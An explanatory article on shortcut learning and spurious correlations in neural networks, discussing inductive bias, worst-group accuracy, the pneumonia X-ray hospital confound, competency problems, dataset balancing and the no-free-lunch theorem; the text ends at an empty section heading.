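# Shortcut learning in neural networks: spurious correlations versus useful inductive biases

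## What a network learns from examples, and what the examples leave open

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model performs its task by a rule that its designers did not intend. The rule works on the training examples and on new examples of the same sort, but it fails when conditions change. The usual example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. Many different rules fit any given set of examples, so a model can generalise, that is, give right answers on cases it was not trained on, only if it favours some of those rules over others. These same preferences, which researchers call inductive biases, also lead networks to shortcuts.

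### Training and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "cow". In supervised learning, designers start from a training set, a collection of inputs that each have a label giving the right answer. A feature is any property of the input that the network can use to make its prediction. The outline of an animal and the colour of the ground beneath it are both features. The training set contains only pictures and labels, so nothing in it marks the outline as more relevant than the ground.

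A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. Given n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, training looks for parameters w that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for one input and ℓ is the loss on that one example. Statisticians call this goal empirical risk minimisation, and it is the standard one for training a network. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them in the direction in which a small change would lower the loss fastest. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most networks are trained with a stochastic version, which estimates the direction from a small batch of examples at each step.

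The formula rewards right answers regardless of the reasons for them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a paper on networks that encode images, explains that standard training will therefore pick up a shortcut feature as long as it helps to lower the error.

A low training loss proves little by itself, since a table of stored answers would also achieve it. Designers therefore hold back some of the data for testing. If they split the data at random, they get an in-distribution test (also called an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed"), in which the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source, or examples in which somebody has deliberately removed or reversed a correlation.

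The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The pictures came from ten sites in the American Southwest, each an example of what researchers call an environment, a part of the data with its own conditions of collection. On pictures that the same cameras took on other days, the classifier named the wrong animal 19.06% of the time. At nine new sites in the same region, with the same species, the error was 41.04%. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The surroundings therefore explain many of the mistakes, but the error at new sites was still more than double the error at the original ones. A crop keeps a little of the background, and lighting and camera type also vary between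 sites.

### Four nested sets of rules

A trained network is a decision rule that assigns an output to every possible input. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sorted these rules into four sets, each inside the one before it. Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

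The largest set contains all possible rules, most of them useless. One example is "answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel", which doesn't fit the training data because the moons have white pixels too. The rules that do fit the training data form a subset. Some of these overfit, meaning they give the right answer for every training picture but go wrong on new pictures of the same kind, as a table of stored answers would.

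A set further in contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. At least three rules in the example qualify. A network could classify the objects by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost set contains the intended rule, in this case shape, which still works when the objects move or change size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but lies outside this innermost set.

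Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, which has separate weights for each pixel position, on these pictures. The network learned to classify them by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing once location no longer matched the label. No number of extra pictures with the same layout would have exposed the problem, because all three rules give the same answers on them.

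An out-of-distribution test also has limits, because it exposes only the shortcuts it breaks. Randomising the size of the objects defeats a rule that counts white pixels, but a network that relies on location would still pass. No test can settle which rule is the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues grant that this is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it. If someone wanted to detect corner positions, location would be the right rule and shape would be the shortcut.

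Animals also learn shortcuts. The same paper recounts an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, in effect running an out-of-distribution test, the ability disappeared.

### Inductive bias and its four sources

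All three rules fitted the stars and moons, so fit to the data cannot explain why the network learned location. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the missing factor a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the term "inductive bias" distinguishes this meaning from other meanings of "bias". "Prior" is a common synonym.

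*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives the example of a learner that has to find out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that prefers size and colour to shape may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that attends only to shape will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit the two examples, so the difference between them comes only from the learners' biases. A learner that reached the first conclusion would wrongly predict that a small blue sphere is stable.

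An inductive bias can rule out some hypotheses completely, or it can rank them, so that the learner adopts a disfavoured rule only if the data support it strongly enough. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls the ranking kind a "soft" inductive bias and argues that good generalisation does not require ruling hypotheses out.

In neural networks, Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser.

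Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. The loss on a single example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. As p approaches 1, the example contributes less to the gradient, so a picture that the network already classifies confidently by location does almost nothing to make it learn shape. Stochastic gradient descent, the optimiser, also favours simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise single examples.

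Architecture is the source of inductive bias that designers control most directly. The standard example is convolution. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the picture, so a star should produce the same response wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that this design would have kept the network from using location in the star-and-moon task.

*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that convolutional networks can infer position from the edge of the picture. Filters run out of pixels near the border, so pictures are commonly padded with zeros. The padding is usually too narrow for every part of the filter to pass over the outermost pixels, and the network can use this unevenness to infer position. In the experiment, networks had to say whether a red or a green block stood on the left. In training, one class always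 appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A network with the usual zero padding scored 99.8% when the test pictures kept this arrangement and 8.4% when they reversed it. With padding wide enough for the whole filter to reach every pixel, the score was 89.7% on both tests. Convolution as ordinarily used therefore discourages rules about location but does not exclude them. Choosing between the networks by in-distribution accuracy would have favored the one that relied on location, because it scored ten points higher on that test.

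Definitions of inductive bias differ on whether to include training data. Mitchell's definition leaves out agreement with the examples, and *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on learners that change their bias as they go, likewise excludes the input data. Gordon and desJardins deliberately widened the definition to cover every factor that influences the choice of a hypothesis, including consistency with the examples. There is a good case for including some data, because it can carry a designer's assumptions about the world into the network. For example, designers often add rotated or enlarged copies of their training pictures, a technique called data augmentation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts this as a sort of inductive bias, because it takes knowledge of the task to say which changes leave the label intact.

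But photographs of cows in pastures also push a network towards "grass means cow", just as rotated copies push it towards ignoring orientation. If the training data is a source of inductive bias, then a misleading correlation in the data is part of that bias, and the line between a prior and a correlation blurs. The narrower definition keeps them separate by placing the correlation in the examples and defining inductive bias as everything else that determines whether the network adopts it. Even under that definition, a shortcut arises only when the examples contain the correlation and the network's inductive bias favours it over the alternatives.

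### Cows, camels and the worst group

The cow-on-the-beach example comes from a small demonstration in which Beery and colleagues showed a commercial image tagger three photographs of cows. Its top labels included "cow" for the animal in an alpine pasture but not for the two by the sea. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea into a thought experiment about telling cows from camels, in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Neither group measured how often such errors happen.

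Suppose a data set has 1,000 pictures, divided as in the table below. One rule classifies pictures by the ground alone, labeling grass as cow and sand as camel. The other uses the animal's shape and is right 92% of the time, whatever the ground.

| Group | Pictures | Ground rule: correct | Shape rule: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
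| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |
| Worst group | | 0% | 92% |

The ground rule has higher average accuracy than the shape rule, 95% to 92%, and it would also score higher on an in-distribution test, which has the same proportions. Yet it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. On a test set with 250 pictures from each group it would score 50%, the same as chance, and if the proportions were reversed it would score 5%. The shape rule would score 92% in each case.

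The last row of the table is the worst-group accuracy. Researchers compute it by dividing the data into one group for each combination of label and spurious feature, measuring the accuracy in each group, and taking the lowest. The ground is the spurious feature here because it correlates with the label in the data, but the intended rule doesn't use it (the exact criteria for "spurious" are in dispute). The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that the intended rule uses it.

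Worst-group accuracy is useful because it is a lower bound on accuracy for any new mixture of the same four groups, as long as accuracy within each group holds steady. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, and a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term. The guarantee covers only the groups that somebody thought to define, so it does not extend to a third habitat or a correlation that nobody noticed.

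Real networks don't follow the ground rule exactly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds have a matching background, the same split as in the table, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. After standard training, the network classified every training picture correctly. On an in-distribution test, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, so this one must have learned something about the birds. It had also fitted the exceptions in the training set in a way that often failed on new ones, perhaps by memorising them.

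A perfect fit to the training data, then, does not determine which rule a network should learn, and a high average score on similar data can hide a bad choice. The network needs some preference among rules, but having one does not guarantee a good choice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that at least one of the generalisations consistent with any training set gets every new case wrong, and a learner that preferred it would do worse than one that declined to answer. Nothing in a preference itself shows whether it will help. The learner that put colour before shape failed to predict which blocks would roll off the table, but it would have done very well at sorting them by paint. Perhaps useful preferences and shortcuts differ only in how well they suit the task. Or perhaps shortcuts have some property of their own that designers could detect before conditions change.

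## Where misleading correlations come from and when one counts as spurious

One property that might distinguish a shortcut is the origin of its correlation. Cows stand on grass more often than on sand, so a data set that pairs cows with grass is accurate in that respect. Other correlations exist only in the data set, because of how it was collected or labelled. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) calls the link between cows and grass "world-induced" and a link created by data collection "sampling-induced". Its example of the latter is a set of bird photographs in which the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures do not. More careful collection would remove the signature problem, but a random sample of cow photographs would still show mostly pasture.

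Most correlations introduced by sampling are accidental, but people also create them on purpose. An attacker can add a small coloured patch to some training pictures and label them all "horse", so that the trained network calls anything with the patch a horse. Researchers also build correlations into benchmarks such as Waterbirds to study them.

Steinmann and colleagues define a correlation as spurious when the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, so a correlation's origin alone doesn't make it spurious. The same feature can be spurious for one task and not for another, as with the stars and moons. For a network meant to sort birds by habitat, the bird's body would be the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues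 object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Location in the star-and-moon task was spurious even though it predicted every training label.

### Chance, common cause and selection

In statistics, "spurious" usually means that a correlation is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a popular test for causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside also changes the second. By this test, a correlation between green ground and cows is not causal, because painting the ground green does not turn a camel into a cow.

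Chance is the simplest source of misleading correlations. Suppose someone records 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features for ten pictures, each as random as a coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so on average about one of the 1,000 will match perfectly. With 100 pictures, a perfect match is practically impossible. Chance correlations weaken as a data set grows, but correlations produced by a common cause or a selection effect persist no matter how many examples are added from the same source.

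A common cause, which statisticians call a confounder, is a third variable that influences both the feature and the label. In the bird example, a bird's traits determine both where it lives and which label it gets (habitat ← traits → label), so habitat and label correlate although neither affects the other.

Selection can create a misleading correlation when some cases are more likely than others to enter the data set. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, gives the example of skin images from a dermatology clinic, which include only patients who have access to the clinic. Two groups might each have 1,000 people, 100 of them ill. If everyone in one group visits the clinic, but only the 100 ill people and 100 of the 900 healthy people in the other group do, the clinic's records will show the disease in 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, although it is equally common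 in both. Group and illness both affect who visits (group → visit ← illness), and the data set contains only the visits.

Labelling can produce a similar effect. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) notes that hospitals may differ in how they diagnose, so the same condition can receive different labels. Whether a network learns such a difference depends on whether it can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this by relabelling a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, across eleven combinations of data set and group. They measured how recognisable each group was by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Where the AUC was below 0.9, as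 for sex in photographs of the retina (0.642), the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the mislabelled patients still benefited from what the network learned about everyone else. In chest X-rays, where networks recognised sex with an AUC of 0.98 or more, the network could learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, and its accuracy on that group fell.

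Designers can't infer these structures from the data alone. Jones and Glocker point out that opposing causal models can fit any training set equally well, so every method for removing bias depends on assuming one of them.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In a study of chest X-rays, several of these mechanisms contributed to a single correlation. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, and separately trained a network to identify which system an image came from.

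| Hospital system | Images | Labelled as pneumonia | Origin correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

A pneumonia network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training.

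The score of 0.931 on the joint test depended heavily on which hospital system each image came from. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images in the two training systems, so an image's source strongly predicted its diagnosis. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the same test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network within one system at a time, where the source can't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its Indiana score of 0.815 was therefore no worse than its scores within the training systems, and it was higher than the Indiana scores of networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725). The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly shows how much the joint test had overstated the network's ability to detect pneumonia.

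Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the two systems changed.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, joint test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
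| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the joint test. With unequal rates, it did better on the joint test and worse in Indiana, and the gap was statistically significant in all four unequal cohorts. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital whenever it helped predict pneumonia. How much this lowered their Indiana scores is less certain, because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the scores' confidence intervals are nearly 0.2 wide.

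The best-known detail of the study is a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The heat maps that highlight the token come from the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals, although Bell and Wang, as well as Ye and colleagues, describe the pneumonia network as having relied on it. The hospital network could identify the hospital even with the corners covered, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

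Using data from only one hospital would not have solved the problem either. A network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common in the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

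Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The correlation between hospital and pneumonia thus came partly from a real difference between patients and partly from a labelling convention, so it does not fit neatly under either "world-induced" or "sampling-induced".

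### Four criteria for "spurious"

Researchers in machine learning seldom use the causal definition. Bell and Wang derived four other criteria from a first sample of 65 papers and then applied them to 222 more. Only 12 of the 287 papers defined spuriousness causally. The other criteria were generalisability (126 papers), relevance (104), harmfulness (80) and human-likeness (53), and some papers used more than one. Bell and Wang suggest that any of the four could explain what went wrong in the X-ray study, though applying them to it does not always give the same answer.

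Under the relevance criterion, a model should use only features that bear on the task. A metal token is spurious because it has nothing to do with the lungs. The portable scanner is harder to classify, because its use suggests that the patient is too ill to move. That is relevant to estimating how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, but not to finding signs of pneumonia in the lungs.

Generalisability requires a correlation to hold on new data, so whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on which data are used. The link between hospital and pneumonia held for new patients at the NIH and Mount Sinai but failed in Indiana. A developer who planned to use the network only at the NIH and Mount Sinai could call the link reliable. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which distributions they mean.

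By the criterion of human-likeness, a feature is spurious if a person doing the same job would not use it. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a token. But doctors do consider a patient's history and symptoms, as Zech and colleagues acknowledge, and their networks were given neither. A doctor who knows that a patient is in intensive care has reason to think pneumonia more likely, and the look of a portable scan carries some of the same information. The criterion would also rule out a real sign of disease that no doctor has yet noticed, which is a problem for developers who want to outperform doctors.

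A correlation can generalise well and still be harmful. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the positive images in the NIH data show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The correlation exists because the tube is an effect of the diagnosis, not because of chance or a common cause. The cue could work in hospitals everywhere and still be dangerous in an emergency department, where the network might miss patients who have not yet been treated. Bell and Wang describe a similar conflict in filters for abusive messages. Messages that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and this pattern is stable across online text, but a filter that relies on it will block harmless mentions of those groups.

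The causal definition has its own difficulty, which Bell and Wang illustrate with moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon determines both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not change the light, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. Yet the correlation is stable, and one could predict changes in the tide fairly well by measuring the light. The correlation would break down only if something, such as street lamps or a tidal barrier, interfered with one effect and not the other.

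Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually depends on what developers expect of a model and is seldom a property of the data itself. This accurately describes how researchers use the word. The causal facts do not depend on anyone's expectations, since moving a token never causes pneumonia. But a designer cannot decide which correlations to avoid from causal facts alone, because they put moonlight and the token in the same category.

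In a few tasks, people can determine exactly which features are relevant. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scores without changing their order cannot affect the result. A model with access to all the features had an R² of 0.85 on the original problems, where 1 means perfect prediction, but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching leaves unchanged scored 0.45 on both. Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the answer, beyond what the core feature provides, in training but not in deployment. Applying this definition requires some knowledge of deployment conditions,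 and in this case that knowledge came from the mathematics.

Other definitions from 2026 still differ widely. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, uses the causal one. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a correlation as spurious if it would be unexpected given a model's broad pretraining data. *UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, counts any attribute A as spurious if it changes the probability of a label Y in the training data (P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y)). By that standard, almost everything a classifier could learn from is spurious. Some researchers have defended a very similar view for language.

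### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences and does not judge by that word alone. The meaning lies in how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues therefore define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. For two equally common labels and features xᵢ that are either present or absent, the condition is

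p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i.

Real data sets do not meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. In the model, a writer thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced supply but, whenever "amazing" appears in a negative one, discards it with probability r and thinks of another. Among the remaining examples with "amazing", the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r), or about 56% if r is 0.2. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change this share but makes the imbalance easier to detect. With 100 occurrences of the word, the deviation from 50% is 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 occurrences it is 11 standard errors.

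Gardner and colleagues applied this test to a large inference data set, where crowd workers had left cues in their wording, and found many more suspect words than earlier methods had. They also gave a trained model single words as input. The model's average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for words weakly associated with it. They admit that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may be different.

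Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the condition groups together different kinds of correlation. He uses a miniature language in which each sentence consists of a food, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and adjective determine whether a sentence is positive. Suppose reviewers like pizza more than sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" would never change a sentence's label.

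A correlation between a word and the label does not show that the word is misleading, and a word can also be relevant without any such correlation. Suppose the positive sentences are split evenly between "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing", and the negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Each of these words appears equally often under both labels, so the data set satisfies the condition for them, yet changing any one of them reverses the meaning of the sentence. This balance is very unlikely to occur naturally, because people would have to negate their adjectives half the time.

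Eisenstein recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it. How often people praise pizza can easily vary between groups of reviewers, while the meaning of "delicious" is much more stable. This is a reason to expect non-causal correlations to be less reliable, though not always. Identifying them requires knowing which words affect the label, and Eisenstein's central claim is that every useful definition of spuriousness depends on such knowledge of the subject.

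Some words are misleading by themselves but still necessary for predicting the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates these from irrelevant words with two tests: whether changing the word would change the label, and whether adding the word to an example with another label would be enough to give that example the original label. The film title "Titanic" in a review usually fails both tests, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" often passes the first test but usually fails the second, so a model needs it but has to combine it with other words. When Joshi and colleagues removed the information about such necessary words from a model's internal representations, its performance dropped significantly.

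### What balancing removes

One way to remove single-word correlations is to balance the data set by adding or deleting examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this either leaves shortcuts in place or removes what the model was supposed to learn.

One example uses four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still fit it by memorising the word pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own. Removing this shortcut would require balancing word pairs as well.

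But sometimes a model can learn a task only from pairs. In the logical function XOR, the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone helps predict the answer, but the two together determine it. If a designer adds examples until each pair of inputs occurs equally often with both answers, a model can no longer learn the function. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep enough of the signal. They accept that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

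They also doubt that complete success would be desirable. Speakers leave much unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. Each assumption is sometimes wrong, so a strict rule would count it as spurious, but a model with no such assumptions could not interpret ordinary sentences. Gardner and colleagues partly agree. They accept that "amazing" is useful to a system that classifies film reviews, and object to it only when the reviews are supposed to test whether a machine understands language. Whether a link between a word and a label counts as a shortcut can therefore depend on the purpose.

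Defaults cause trouble when a model applies them with too much confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier a sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film had turned out differently than expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier rated it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing a prediction back to the input all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models that can decline to answer or ask for more context in such cases. They defend defaults in general but make an exception for social stereotypes. A link between a profession and a gender may be common in text and could serve as a default, but they would still try to keep models from learning it because of the harm it can do.

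## How a built-in preference helps a network generalise

Schwartz and Stanovsky's defence of defaults in language has a mathematical counterpart in the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem shows that a learner with no assumptions about which rules are likely cannot beat guessing on new cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) states that on yes-or-no problems, every learner is right on exactly 50% of the examples it has not seen, averaged over every possible labelling.

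For example, three bits can form eight inputs, from 000 to 111. Each input can have the label 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose the training data give the label 0 to 000, 001 and 010, and the label 1 to 100, 101 and 110. Four of the 256 functions fit these data, one for each way of labelling the two unseen inputs, 011 and 111. In the training data, every label equals the first bit. Learner A applies this rule to the unseen inputs, labelling 011 as 0 and 111 as 1. Learner B reverses the rule for those two inputs, labelling 011 as 1 and 111 as 0.

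| True labels of 011 and 111 | Learner A (0, 1) | Learner B (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other pair of answers has the same average, because each unseen label is 0 in two of the functions and 1 in the other two. A seventh labelled example would not help predict the eighth, because the two remaining functions would label it differently.

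The result depends on giving the four functions equal weight. If the first-bit function had a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, A would score 80% on average and B 20%. Equal weights are a strange assumption about the world. Goldblum and colleagues point out that someone who made this assumption would have to call 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, even after seeing a million 1s in a row.

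### Why simple functions suit real data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are far from a uniform sample of possible ones, and they measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An average over all possible labellings therefore consists almost entirely of noise, with a negligible share of learnable problems.

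Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a set of speech recordings to 8.36 GB. When they shuffled the data first, the same method reduced the reviews only to 836.7 MB and the recordings only to 9.69 GB, so much of the saving came from the order of the data and not from a wasteful file format.

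Those figures describe inputs, but the theorem is about labels. Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels using trained networks. If a network assigns the right label a probability p, that label takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Listing one of ten classes directly takes 3.3 bits per picture, but a network that assigns the right class a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 0.15 bits. Even including the space needed to describe the network, the method stored the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (two standard collections of small photographs), in much less space than a direct list.

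The other half of the argument is that networks favour simple data. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3 might have learned this from its training text, but untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

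This is a good answer to the theorem, but it explains only why a network does well on new examples from the same source. Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on out-of-distribution tests as a separate question. A shortcut such as "grass means cow" is also a short rule. A data set can be highly compressible because it contains a shortcut, and a preference for simplicity may then favour the shortcut, as experiments with competing features confirm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite preference for hard problems, because a trivial solution to a problem like vision, which took evolution millions of years to solve, probably relies on something superficial.

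### What a convolution builds in

Designers can also build in a preference that is much more specific than simplicity. Take a layer that receives a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and returns 16 values for each position. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input:

(32 × 32 × 3) × (32 × 32 × 16) = 3,072 × 16,384 ≈ 50.3 million weights.

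A convolution with 16 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in 3 channels, needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 432 weights, not counting the constant usually added to each filter. It needs so few because it makes two assumptions. The first is locality, meaning that each output depends only on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. With 27 weights for each of the 16,384 outputs, this reduces the total to 442,368. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so all 1,024 positions can share one set of filters, which leaves 432 weights. The fully connected layer could do the same computation with most of its weights at zero and the rest in matching sets, but it would have to learn from examples the arrangement that a convolution has built in.

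Locality is a poor assumption for most tables because the order of the columns is arbitrary. If they hold age, income and postcode, there is no reason to expect a filter over neighbouring columns to find a useful pattern. Sharing weights across positions is wrong when meaning depends on position, as in a written number, where a 7 in the tens column is worth ten times a 7 in the units column. Later layers can sometimes recover the position, as they did through the zero padding in Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment.

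A network can generalise well even when one of its built-in assumptions is wrong for the data. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into pictures, one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well although the pictures lacked the spatial structure that convolutional networks assume. A theoretical limit on the error, calculated only from how far the trained networks could be compressed, accounted for most of their performance. The networks' general preference for simple functions therefore seems to have persisted despite the mismatch.

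Goldblum and colleagues recommend soft inductive biases, such as a mild penalty on complexity, over hard restrictions. In one test they averaged the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, and a large transformer. GoogLeNet did better on the CIFAR images, while the transformer did better on the much larger ImageNet dataset. With a penalty for departing from GoogLeNet, the combination did well on both.

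They also argue that designers can safely automate the choice of a model for a task. If a designer used 20,000 held-out examples to compare 100 million models, the gap between the chosen model's validation and test errors would be less than 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. This guarantee assumes the test data come from the same source as the validation data.

### Architecture or optimiser?

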